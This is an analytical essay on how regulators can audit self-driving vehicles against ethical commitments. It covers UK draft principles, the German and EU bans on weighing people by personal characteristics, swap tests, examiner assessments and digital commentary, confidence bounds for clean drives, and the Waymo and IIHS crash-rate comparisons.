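The tenth principle is more exact, requiring a company that compares its vehicles with human drivers to use data from comparable places and circumstances, and from British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. This rules out the good-weather comparison that Bonnefon and colleagues warned against.

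The department considered three other principles but left them out. It thought that the ability to drive without human monitoring was already implicit, and that cyber resilience and explainability belonged elsewhere in the regulatory system. The consultation document states where the government is developing its approach to cyber security but gives no equivalent for explainability, although Bonnefon and colleagues treat explanation as an ethical duty. The department also left passenger wellbeing, software updates and cooperation with investigations to other parts of the system, such as the conditions attached to an authorisation.

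The department also rejected a numerical target. Few self-driving vehicles operate in Britain, so nobody could collect enough data to show whether they met the target, and collision statistics would arrive too late to help with authorisation. The draft instead describes behaviours that an authority can test, as British agencies have already done in adapting the driving examiner's assessment framework. The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such a driver. This holds only if the tests cover the situations that cause harm. All the cars in a fleet run the same software, so an error the tests miss would occur in every car.

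The Department for Transport received 80 responses to an earlier call for evidence. Of the 53 people and organisations that gave a view on how the principles would work before deployment, 45% agreed with the government's account and 23% disagreed. Some critics said the account relied too heavily on manufacturers' safety cases, with too little independent scrutiny, and compared it unfavourably with the regulation of medicines. The department's breakdown shows no responses from disability groups, though the seventh principle names disabled people among those who need particular consideration.

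### Checking the ban on weighing people

Two laws turn an ethical principle about unavoidable collisions into a legal duty. Section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act requires an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If danger to one person or another is unavoidable, the system must not weigh one against the other by personal characteristics. EU Regulation 2022/1426 contains a similar ban. Both laws apply to how the system is designed, so a regulator can enforce them before a crash happens.

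If a planner is made of explicit rules, an auditor can check that neither its cost function nor its input data includes age or sex. An auditor cannot check an end-to-end system this way, and the system may have learned a preference from the drivers in its training data. A manufacturer could argue that its system does not "provide for" a weighting that no engineer put there. Regulators would need to explicitly reject that argument, or the ban would have the least effect on the systems that are hardest to inspect.

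An auditor could apply metamorphic testing to such a system with, for example, 1,000 simulated scenes in which the car will hit either an older person on the left or a younger one on the right. The auditor would run each scene, swap the two people and run it again. A car that ignores who they are should hit the same side both times, so the auditor would look for scenes in which it changes sides and hits the same person again.

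Learned systems can also change their choice for trivial reasons, such as a slightly different shadow. Suppose the car changes sides in 60 of the 1,000 scenes. If it hits the older person both times in 31 of these and the younger person both times in 29, the changes are probably noise. If it hits the older person both times in 55 of them, the pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Even then, the auditor would not know the cause. The system might value older people less, or it might detect them later because of their posture or clothing. *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to practitioners at a large carmaker, the colour of a pedestrian's clothes could already cause a system to miss part or all of the person. Detecting someone late is arguably not the same as valuing them less, so the car might comply with the ban and still break a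 promise to protect everyone equally. The auditor would also have to run the swap test for other characteristics, such as sex and disability, and repeat it after each retraining. This work requires access to the software and to a realistic simulator, so in practice the auditor usually needs the manufacturer's cooperation.

### The American objection

US federal vehicle standards must be objective and measurable, so that manufacturers can determine for themselves whether they comply. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, asked for views on how the draft UN text would fit this system in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (January 2026). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported adopting the text at the UN but objected to making much of it US law. It pointed out that the draft did not define the baseline for a careful human driver or specify how much validation was enough. It also argued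 that regulating a company's processes "does not establish a safety performance floor", and that third-party review would not remove the subjectivity.

The Alliance's point about the missing minimum standard is sound, although the Alliance has an interest in lighter regulation and, in the same letter, also objected to the draft's simulation rules as too prescriptive. British critics who wanted tougher scrutiny also worried about how much depends on the manufacturer's own account. But the Alliance would limit the duty to produce safety cases, whereas the British critics would have outsiders examine them more closely.

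As of March 2026, the United States had no federal regulation specific to ADS. Sidley thought the country would almost certainly not write the UN text into its own rules, but that the text could still influence what American regulators regard as credible evidence. A bill before Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would expand NHTSA's authority over self-driving vehicles.

### What companies can show an auditor

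Regulators respond to demands for fixed tests by arguing that no list of tests could cover driving. Ten features of a scene, each with ten possible values, make ten billion combinations. According to the preamble of the EU regulation (on EUR-Lex), automated driving systems are so complex that authorities need the manufacturer's documentation in addition to tests. A fixed list would also encourage companies to prepare their cars for the listed scenes. An auditor can ask how the company searched for dangerous situations that nobody had listed.

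How well these audits work depends on whether companies know when they have tested enough. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine testing specialists at nine companies in six countries. They found no single criterion for ending a test phase or releasing a system. The specialists used performance measures, scenario coverage, mileage and regulatory requirements, but two also relied partly on engineering experience where the boundary was unclear. Two said time and resources influenced how much they tested. One built structured safety arguments of the kind the UN rules require, but still found it difficult to define "safe enough" in the argument's top-level claim.

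The researchers interviewed nine people, seven of whom they recruited through existing contacts, and asked about testing in general, not ethics. The interviews still suggest why an auditor should ask for the reason testing stopped as well as for the results. A company's file might look the same whether it ended its cyclist tests because the results had stabilised or because the track booking ran out.

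The interviews also reveal two ways a company could follow its procedures and still put an unsafe car on the road. One specialist described occasional critical failures that the team struggled to reproduce. A company can log such a failure, investigate it and close the report as its procedures require without finding the fault. Another specialist explained that a learned model may behave differently after engineers compress and convert it to run on the vehicle's computer. An auditor therefore has to establish which version produced the test results. After approval, the EU regulation helps with this by requiring the vehicle's event records to identify the software version that was running.

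End-to-end systems make it even harder to judge whether testing is sufficient. In the study by Song and colleagues at the carmaker, practitioners proposed twelve open questions about testing, and five of the practitioners rated the questions for importance and urgency. Two questions tied for the highest rating, 4.4 out of 5: how a system's architecture should affect the way engineers test it, and how to argue that the testing of an end-to-end system is complete. The researchers found sixteen relevant papers in the literature on the first question, all about generating difficult scenarios, but only one on the second. The method in that paper makes coverage more systematic but does not guarantee completeness.

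The field does not yet have an argument that would show testing is complete, so an auditor can't expect a manufacturer to present one. But the auditor can reject a claim of completeness, ask the manufacturer to list the situations it hasn't tested, and restrict the operational design domain to exclude them. A company with no evidence about cyclists in the dark, for instance, could receive approval for daytime only. Under the EU regulation, the authority may also run its own tests to check any of the performance requirements, which makes it less dependent on what the manufacturer chooses to disclose.

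## Assessed drives on public roads

An authority can also test a car as it would a learner driver, by having an examiner ride in it through ordinary traffic and assess what it does. The examiner acts as the test oracle and can apply criteria such as "considerate" that programmers have struggled to write as assertions. The main weakness is that an hour's drive contains few encounters of any one kind.

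### How examiners mark a person

The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) runs Britain's driving test. Its *Guide to assessment and marking* tells examiners to define the correct outcome first, such as a safe approach to a junction, and then grade any deviation from it. Most of its examples are about pulling out of a junction.

| Grade | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Not worth recording | Turning the steering wheel while stationary | None |
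| Driving fault | The candidate looks but misjudges the distance, and an approaching vehicle slows down safely | 16 of these fail the test |
| Serious fault | The candidate does not look properly and is unaware of anyone who might be there | One fails the test |
| Dangerous fault | The candidate does not look properly, and the examiner has to act to prevent a collision | One fails the test |

Examiners have discretion over the grade, but the guide gives them questions to ask. If the rest of the drive had been perfect, would this fault alone justify failing the candidate? If it were the sixteenth minor fault, could the examiner defend the result? Examiners wait until an event is over to mark it. They may treat a minor fault as serious if the candidate keeps repeating it, for example by never checking the mirrors. DVSA trains examiners to a uniform standard and supervises them in the field.

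In the junction examples, the difference between a driving fault and a serious fault is whether the candidate looked. An examiner can see a person's head turn, but needs data from the software to apply this marking scheme to a car, for the reason Harper and colleagues gave about blind-spot checks.

### The British and Dutch benchmarks

DVSA and the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), which approves new vehicle models, have written a set of behavioural competencies for automated vehicles. These are driving skills that an assessor can observe, such as keeping a safe distance. The Department for Transport says the agencies applied "the assessment framework for driving examiners" to vehicles. This could mean either the scheme that examiners use to mark learners or the much stricter one that DVSA uses to select new examiners.

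DVSA's *Driving Examiner Recruitment Assessment Drive* (2025) describes the driving test for people applying to become examiners. Applicants drive for about 45 minutes on various types of road while an assessor rates them on 12 competencies, including speed, separation distance and anticipation. They should watch for "the very young or less mobile pedestrian" and slow down for hazards without being overcautious or holding up other traffic. For about five minutes, they also describe what they observe, how they rank the risks and what they plan to do. Applicants must drive to a consistently high standard to pass, whereas a learner can pass with 15 driving faults. A self-driving car that regularly made other drivers slow down at junctions might pass the learner test but fail this one.

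The agencies will first use the competencies to assess driverless pilot services. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) describes the competencies as a supporting assessment alongside the audit, the safety case and spot tests. The VCA issues the order that allows a pilot vehicle onto the road and can attach conditions to the order, but the minister makes the final decision. An examiner's discretion over a single fault is therefore part of a much wider official discretion over the whole application. The public has had little chance to see how either works in practice. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reported in September that nobody had used the permit route for driverless passenger services. London's first robotaxis, which Wayve runs with Uber, have private hire licences and must carry a human driver.

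The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering an assessment for automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed within a motorway lane. The assessment would compare the car with a careful and competent driver in categories drawn from several human driving standards. RDW has chosen the stricter kind of benchmark. According to the Department for Transport, RDW defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the examiner training programme at CBR, the Dutch driving test organisation.

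Esra van Dam, a scientist at the Dutch research organisation TNO, asks in *Scenario-based validation of ALKS key step towards automated driving* (2024) what "competent and careful" means for these systems and how to measure it. RDW's definition answers the first question by specifying how good the human driver is, but assessors still have to decide how far the car may fall short in one category if it does better in another. A good result would also be weak evidence of how the car treats cyclists and pedestrians, since it rarely meets any in a motorway lane.

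CBR has also considered giving the car itself a licence. Its research manager, René Claesen, described an "S licence" that a vehicle would earn by passing an exam, AutoRAI reported. Pitane Blue describes a plan with three stages: virtual traffic situations, a test track and a drive on public roads. The first candidate would be a simple vehicle that follows a fixed route of a few kilometres. An exam for such a vehicle could be fairly thorough because the examiner could inspect every junction and crossing on the route, which would be impossible for a car licensed to drive throughout London.

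Standards bodies are trying to make the competencies comparable between vehicles. BSI, the British standards body, has drafted a taxonomy of driving behaviours and related competencies. AVSC, an industry consortium, has published a list of basic behaviours and a way to derive measurements for them. AVSC calls a competency assessment a "directional indication" of safety and a starting point for further assessment, which is a weaker claim than a licence implies.

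### Digital commentary driving

The talk-through in DVSA's selection test is a form of commentary driving, in which drivers say aloud what they can see, what they expect to happen and what they plan to do. Trainers of police drivers also use it. *A review of CAV safety benchmarking* (Reed, Balcombe and colleagues, 2021) proposes an equivalent for self-driving cars called digital commentary driving. Nick Reed led this work and was also first author on the paper that proposed ethical goal functions.

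The car continuously reports its perceptions, decisions, reactions and the results as a standard set of data, not as speech. The right-hand column of this table is an invented example for a car coming up behind a cyclist.

| Stage | What the car reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Each object, when the car detected and classified it, its distance, and the car's confidence | Cyclist, first detected at 70 m, 96% confidence |
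| Decision | How it ranks hazards and goals | Cyclist first, oncoming van second; safety before arrival time |
| Reaction | Planned path and target speed | Follow at 18 km/h, then pass with a gap of 1.6 m |
| Feedback | Closest approach, speed at that moment, and any rule broken | 1.5 m at 35 km/h; no rule broken |

With this record, an examiner could grade the junction error as a driving fault if the car detected the approaching vehicle but misjudged its speed, and as a serious fault if the car never detected it. Reed and colleagues estimate the data at about a megabyte per hour. In an interview for MotorPro's *How do we keep AVs safe on the road?*, Reed says that companies would share the data only with an authorised regulator. Under an international protocol from the ITU (2022), the UN's telecommunications agency, vehicles also report what they perceive in a standard format.

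The commentary contains only what the car has perceived, so an examiner is still needed. Reed and colleagues note that if the car fails to detect a red light, it will not record that it drove through one. It also will not report the true gap to a cyclist whose position it has misjudged. Reed and colleagues suggest using expert observers in the vehicle, or monitoring from other vehicles or the roadside, to catch events that the car misses.

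A driver's spoken commentary shows which hazards the driver considers important, partly because speech is slow. People convey only about 39 bits of information per second, so drivers have to choose what to mention. A car can list 200 objects at once, so including a child on the list is weak evidence that the car gave the child priority. The examiner would have to check how the car ranked the child relative to the other objects.

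Some systems, such as end-to-end networks, may never produce that ranking. Reed and colleagues selected data they believed any automated vehicle must calculate to drive, although they accept that some processing in machine-learning systems may be inaccessible. The developer of an end-to-end network could train an extra output to produce a ranking, but it might have little to do with how the car drives. Testers could check this in simulation by removing the top-ranked hazard. If the car had supposedly slowed down for a cyclist but still slows down in the same place without the cyclist, the commentary was wrong.

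Reed and colleagues based the proposal on a literature review and interviews with six people from the field. They recommended trials to set benchmarks by comparing data from automated drives with data from expert human drivers. As Reed told MotorPro, the data does not by itself define careful and competent driving. For example, a regulator could know exactly when a car detected a cyclist but have no agreed limit for how late detection can be.

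### What a clean drive proves

Suppose a car leaves too small a gap in a proportion p of its encounters with cyclists. If the encounters are independent, the probability of n encounters in a row without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 encounters without a violation, a tester can rule out violation rates above about 1 in 100. Ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such encounters.

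If a car passes 20 cyclists during a 45-minute drive and leaves all of them enough room, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of passing too closely is about 14%. A car that passes one cyclist in ten too closely still has a 12% chance of leaving all 20 enough room. If its maker may try five times and report only the best result, the chance rises to 48%, so an authority needs to count every attempt.

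A short drive is much better at exposing common faults than rare ones. A car that mishandles one in five encounters with cyclists has a 99% chance of making at least one mistake in 20 encounters. One bad mistake also disproves a claim that the car never makes that mistake, however many encounters it handled correctly before.

The formula assumes that the encounters are independent and resemble those the car will meet in service. Passing the same cyclist 300 times on the same sunny street is closer to one test than to 300, because the software will probably do much the same thing each time. A good examiner deliberately breaks the second assumption by choosing difficult encounters. *Optimisation of the Practical Driving Test* describes the human driving test as an adaptive assessment, in which the examiner adjusts the test while observing the candidate. An examiner who doubts how a car treats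 children might direct it past a school when classes end. This finds faults sooner, but the resulting violation rate cannot be quoted as the rate in ordinary traffic.

For deaths, the numbers are far larger. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, treated each mile as an independent trial. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the number of miles without a death needed to show with 95% confidence that a car is no worse is

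n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death along the way would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. To estimate the car's own death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles. Only vehicles already in service could cover such distances.

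Even minor crashes are so rare that an examiner learns little from a drive without one. Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir (2019), in *Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads*, calculate that British drivers had one police-reported accident per 2.4 million miles in 2016. At that rate, human drivers would have one such accident in about 160,000 assessed drives of 15 miles each. Koopman and colleagues add that fixing a fault found on the road changes the software and may introduce new faults, so the mileage count would have to start again. An examiner therefore has to judge behaviour that occurs many times an hour, such as gaps, speeds and hesitations, and someone else has to show that this behaviour predicts harm.

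### When a few questions are enough

The 3/n rule uses no information about how the car makes decisions, so each clean encounter adds only a little confidence. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown and colleagues (2021) ask how much shorter a test could be if the tester knew more about how the agent makes decisions. They describe their goal as a kind of driver's test that checks an agent's values with as few questions as possible.

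The earlier example of the cyclist and the solid line shows how this can work. With the other weights fixed, crossing the line (C) scored better than staying behind (A) or squeezing past (B) whenever each 1-in-10-million risk of injury counted for between about 2.2 and 40 points. Suppose the public has settled on 10 points. A tester can check whether the car ranks C above B and C above A. If it does both, its weight is between about 2.2 and 40 points, and any car in that range makes the choice the public wants.

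The same two answers also cover a version with a 400-second wait, in which C is best for any weight between 2.2 and 760. The tester doesn't need to ask about that version separately, because the first range lies inside this one. Brown and colleagues show more generally that each preference rules out some combinations of weights, and that many possible questions are redundant because the answers to other questions already imply theirs. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed-length test can verify an agent across an infinite set of environments.

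Their exact guarantees depend on assumptions that a road vehicle meets only in part.

| Assumption | Does a road vehicle meet it? |
|---|---|
| The tester has an exact statement of the human values | No. People disagree about when a car may speed, and no authority has adopted a complete ethical goal function |
| The agent's values are a weighted sum of features that the tester also uses | Sometimes, if the planner has an explicit cost function. A strict ranking of rules is not a weighted sum, and an end-to-end network may have no such features |
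| The agent always takes the best action according to its own values | No. Planners approximate and look only seconds ahead, and they act on perceptions that may be wrong |
| The tester can ask about the agent's values or preferences and get true answers | Only with access to the software. A passenger sees only actions |

The third assumption is the hardest to meet. A car that prefers a wide gap but occasionally fails to detect a cyclist can answer every question correctly and still hit one. The inconsistent end-to-end systems in Li and colleagues' simulations don't meet this assumption either. For testers who can only observe actions, Brown and colleagues offer heuristic tests, but these can pass an agent whose values are wrong.

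The theory could still shorten one part of an audit. If a regulator had adopted a goal function and a car's planner used a weighted sum of the same attributes, a few well-chosen comparisons could confirm that the planner's weights lead to the same choices as the regulator's function.

### Why the human test can be short

By the 3/n rule, a human driving test proves almost nothing. If a learner deals correctly with 20 pedestrians, the result is still statistically consistent with their endangering one in eight of the pedestrians they meet afterwards. Examiners pass learners anyway because they already know a lot about people. Learners have spent years around pedestrians, usually as pedestrians themselves, and don't want to hurt anybody. A learner who stops for a man in a red coat will also stop for a woman in a green one. Reed and colleagues similarly argue that the Highway Code's vague rules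 work for people because instincts for safety and cooperation fill the gaps.

The eyesight check in DVSA's guide relies on the same kind of knowledge. The candidate reads a number plate from 20 metres away in good daylight. This brief check works because a person who can read the plate can also see and recognise a child at that distance. A camera system might read the plate and still miss the child, because engineers may have trained separate networks for the two tasks.

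An examiner assessing a car cannot assume that it has the perception and general knowledge expected of a human driver. Engineers at the carmaker studied by Song and colleagues had found that the colour of a pedestrian's clothes could make a system miss part or all of the person, a problem that driving examiners have no reason to test for in human candidates. Cars built on large models trained on text and video may have more of the general knowledge that people use when driving, such as that a child may follow a ball into the road. But examiners would need evidence that this knowledge affects when the car brakes.

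The driving test for humans is not very demanding either. Reed and colleagues cite research showing that drivers' collision risk is likely highest in their first 1,000 miles after passing, and conclude that an equivalent test would be insufficient for automated vehicles.

Unlike a learner's result, a car's result can apply to every vehicle with the same software and sensors. An agency could not watch each learner pass 30,000 cyclists before issuing a licence, but at 20 cyclists per drive it could reach that number for a car model in 1,500 drives, or about 1,100 hours of examiners' time. It would have to vary the streets, the weather and the riders enough to make the encounters close to independent. An agency could do this once per model, but probably not for every software update.

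## Crash, violation and monitoring records of vehicles in service

A fleet in daily service covers enough miles to produce useful crash statistics, whereas an examiner's drive contains too few encounters to measure rare harm. Fleet records can test three of the published commitments: that the vehicles cause less harm than human drivers, that they do not shift harm onto people outside the car, and that they obey traffic law. For one company, Waymo, the evidence is now strong on the first commitment and thinner on the second, and there is little public evidence on the third.

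### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs robotaxis in several American cities. The company's own study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025 with nobody behind the wheel.

The comparison needs crash counts and mileage for both the robotaxis and human drivers. Waymo publishes its mileage, and its crash counts come from reports that operators must file with NHTSA under a federal order called the Standing General Order. For human drivers, the team used police crash records and traffic estimates for passenger vehicles on similar roads in the same cities.

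Waymo describes two adjustments to the crash figures for human drivers. The first counts every 68 recorded injury crashes as 100, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. The second gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because a city-wide average includes quiet suburbs that robotaxis seldom visit.

With these adjustments, the rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower than the human benchmark, and none of the eleven crash types was significantly more frequent. According to the Department for Transport, Waymo reported 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists and with motorcyclists.

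The company has since extended the record to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the benchmark of 3.77. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%, so the correction does not by itself explain the difference. The cars had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. These counts include crashes that other people caused.

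The distance is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show that they are no worse than human drivers. But Waymo's headline figure combines deaths with serious injuries, and the miles come from many versions of the software, each of which the European expert group would judge separately.

### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It started with the same federal reports, which include events as trivial as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. The researchers read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police, leaving aside damage to expensive sensors. Of 736 incidents between 2021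 and 2024, 159 met or might have met this test, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars without a human driver.

Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's vehicles had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower overall, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher than the human rate, though that figure is based on two crashes.

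The IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's latest figure of 82%. It counted 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, both less than half the corresponding rates Waymo reported. IIHS used a stricter definition that excluded minor injuries from Waymo's count, and it did not adjust the human rate for unreported crashes or weight it towards busy streets. Because two such different methods agree on the size of the reduction, it is hard to attribute the result to a choice made by Waymo.

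Both benchmarks reflect average human driving, which includes driving by people who are drunk or looking at a phone. The comparison in the British draft principles is with sober, attentive and law-abiding drivers. A self-driving car could have far fewer crashes than the average driver but a smaller advantage, or none, over a careful one. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating the average does not make a vehicle "safe", but they defend the average as a simple benchmark that researchers can update quickly.

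### How much cyclists gain

The studies' results differ for cyclists. Teoh and colleagues found three crashes between driverless Waymo cars and cyclists, compared with about 2.5 expected at the human rate. With so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from 62% below the human rate to 3.7 times as high. Kusano and colleagues, whose data covered mostly the same period, found a statistically significant reduction in injury crashes with cyclists.

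The choice of human benchmark explains much of the difference. The IIHS figures are 11,198 crashes with cyclists over 222 billion miles of human driving, or 0.05 per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have about 14 such crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, compared with 65 under Waymo's benchmark. The table shows the same rough calculation for the other groups.

| Person outside the car | Waymo's injury crashes to June 2026 | Expected from Waymo's benchmark | Expected from IIHS's human rates |
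|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 23 |
| Cyclist | 9 | 65 | 14 |
| Motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 14 |

Pedestrians fare much better with self-driving vehicles than with human drivers on either benchmark. For cyclists and motorcyclists, the difference between the first and last columns could be due to chance.

The last column probably makes Waymo look worse than it should. Correcting for unreported injuries would raise the expected number of crashes from 14 to about 20, which would make Waymo's 9 a convincing reduction. IIHS also used whole urban areas, so its San Francisco figures include Oakland, whereas Waymo's cars spend much of their time on dense streets with more people walking and cycling. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The evidence therefore supports the claim that Waymo's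 cars have not raised the risk to cyclists, but the 86% reduction the company reports depends heavily on how it models the streets.

An outsider can check part of that model. Waymo (2025) lists downloadable files of its miles by location, its crashes with their federal identifiers, and its comparisons with the benchmark.

### Empty cars and other companies

Robotaxis often drive without passengers. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car, which had nobody inside to injure. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) estimated how much this lowers the injury rate for driverless cars from all companies that file federal reports. Among the more severe crashes, somebody was injured in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. The figure was 44% when the driverless car had a passenger, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap.

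Fewer injuries are a benefit, but the absence of injuries inside an empty car is not evidence that the car protects passengers. Injuries to pedestrians and cyclists are a better test, since an empty car can hurt them as badly as a full one. Empty cars also add traffic. If robotaxis had 60% fewer injury crashes per mile but tripled the miles driven, injury crashes would rise by a fifth. Teoh and colleagues warn that extra traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit to the population.

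No federal rule requires companies to publish their mileage, so outsiders can seldom calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors. California's filings allowed an early comparison in San Francisco, and *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise, a General Motors company, had a higher crash rate there than Waymo. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 reportable crashes involving driverless Cruise cars before the company stopped driverless operation in October 2023. They judged that the Cruise car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 22% of these crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo. These percentages are shares of each company's own crashes, so a company with few crashes could still have a high percentage.

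Jang's study includes every company because it compares the proportion of crashes of each type, which doesn't require mileage data. The share of collisions in which one vehicle turns across another's path was less than half that among human drivers' crashes, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was also much lower. Such a result can locate weaknesses but cannot show that a fleet is safe, because a company's share of turning collisions would also fall if it halved those collisions and doubled every other type.

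Selecting the driverless crashes takes care because companies record them differently. When a car has no human driver, Waymo enters "none" as the driver type, whereas Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that searching the records from 2021 to 2024 for "none" returns 455 Waymo incidents and one from another company. A researcher who missed this could publish a result about Waymo as if it described the whole industry.

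The federal order applies only to American roads, so none of these studies covers the robotaxi fleets in Chinese cities. Testing those fleets in the same way would require each operator's mileage, a complete list of its crashes, and police data for comparable streets.

### Harm that an average can hide

Checking a commitment to put no category of road user at greater risk requires separate figures for each category, and the categories must be narrow enough. The columns in this invented example show injuries over the same distance.

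| Person injured | Human drivers | Automated vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 300 | 60 |
| Cyclists | 60 | 15 |
| Pedestrians who do not use a wheelchair | 95 | 20 |
| Pedestrians who use a wheelchair | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 460 | 105 |

Total injuries fall by 77%. A company that reported all pedestrians together could also truthfully announce that pedestrian injuries fell from 100 to 30, even though injuries to wheelchair users doubled. The software may predict wheelchair users' movements badly.

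Waymo publishes separate results for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and for different cities, but does not divide injured people by age or disability. Crash records for human drivers also have gaps. Teoh and colleagues had to leave out electric scooters and similar devices because the police data did not identify them.

Better record-keeping would not solve the problem soon. Suppose one in a hundred pedestrians injured by human drivers uses a wheelchair. Waymo's human benchmark of 93 pedestrian crashes in 271 million miles would then include about one with a wheelchair user. Even if Waymo's cars had no such crashes over that distance, the 3/n rule would rule out only a risk more than about three times that of human drivers. For small groups, tests of whether the car detects them and measurements of how much room it leaves them will provide useful evidence long before injury counts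 do.

Crash records are also hard to compare between neighbourhoods. Waymo must have fairly detailed data on where its cars drive, because it uses them to weight its benchmark, but it publishes no comparisons below city level. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about 56 injury crashes over the distance Waymo covered. A neighbourhood with a twentieth of that total would have had fewer than three, too few to show whether its residents had benefited less than everyone else. A regulator could instead compare how fast the cars drive and how close they come to pedestrians in each neighbourhood, since these can be measured on every trip.

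### Traffic violations

Until recently, police in California had no workable way to ticket a driverless car. The Miami Herald reported that driverless cars had broken traffic laws without penalty. Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), in force since 1 July, an officer who sees an apparent violation can issue a notice to the manufacturer. The officer may tell the car's remote operator, and either leaves the notice where the registration papers are kept or hands it to a company representative at the scene.

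The manufacturer must forward the notice to the state Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer believed that the car's driving put somebody at risk of injury and marked the notice for priority review. A company that misses the deadline may lose its permit to operate driverless cars. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the DMV investigates after a notice and decides what the company has to fix. If the company cannot fix the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit.

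The notices give the DMV a record of individual violations but do not measure how often a fleet breaks the law. Suppose one company's cars commit 1,000 violations in a month on quiet streets and officers see five, while another company's cars commit 200 in a busy centre and officers see 20. The fleet with fewer violations would receive four times as many notices. Comparing the notices with human tickets has the same flaw, because officers miss most human violations too.

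A regulator could get a better count of violations from the cars' own records. It could run automatic checks, like those Harper and colleagues wrote for the Highway Code, on a random sample of recorded drives and report, for example, how many times cars crossed a solid line per thousand miles. Someone would still have to review the reason for each violation.

### Incidents that leave no public record

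The federal reports cover crashes, so they normally leave out close passes without contact, as do the UN draft's reporting thresholds. The federal reports therefore provide little of the data on near-collisions and sudden braking that the European expert group wanted.

Waymo's published comparison with human drivers also leaves out injuries from crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, because police records do not normally list untouched vehicles among those involved. Suppose a car pulls across a cycle lane and a rider swerves, falls and breaks a wrist without touching the car. The operator may have to report this to NHTSA if somebody alleges that the car contributed, but the comparison would not count it. Leaving out such crashes makes the comparison fairer, but it omits a kind of harm that matters for a promise to give cyclists enough room.

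NHTSA also raised the reporting threshold in June 2025 by adding minimum amounts of property damage, similar to those in police reporting rules. Teoh and colleagues welcome the change because they had to discard 78% of the incidents they reviewed. But the regulator no longer receives reports of some minor contacts, which might reveal a fault before it injures anyone.

Another weakness of the federal reports is that operators write the descriptions. Jang asked a language model to determine from these descriptions which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other. The model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven of them, though it had been told to rely on the geometry of the contact. Jang attributes this to how operators frame events. Some descriptions also omit important facts. In 18% of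 the crashes in which an airbag had deployed, the description did not mention the airbag and the model classified the crash as too minor to report to the police.

### What a recorder can explain

Most modern cars have an event data recorder, which saves data such as speed and braking from roughly the last five seconds before a crash. UN rules for automated lane keeping require another recorder that logs when the system was on, when it signalled the driver to take over and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. An investigator can combine the two records to establish whether the driver or the system was in control and how the car moved.

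These records don't show why a vehicle moved as it did. Suppose a car slows from 40 to 20 km/h beside a cyclist. It may have slowed to give the rider room, or because it misclassified a shadow as an obstacle, misread a speed limit sign, or followed advice from a remote assistant. Only the first reason is evidence that the car takes cyclists' safety into account, but all four could produce the same speed and braking data.

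The federal crash reports do not show who made the driving decisions before a crash. They use the same category for a remote operator who steers the car and a remote assistant who only advises it. They also cover crashes in which the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, but they have no field for whether it was still driving just before impact. Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA record both facts.

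Robotaxi companies keep much richer data, including what the sensors recorded. With these data and the same version of the software, an engineer could replay a real encounter with the cyclist removed, just as testers could check a digital commentary in simulation. This is possible only if the company keeps the data and lets an investigator use them.

### IEEE 7001 and the ethical black box

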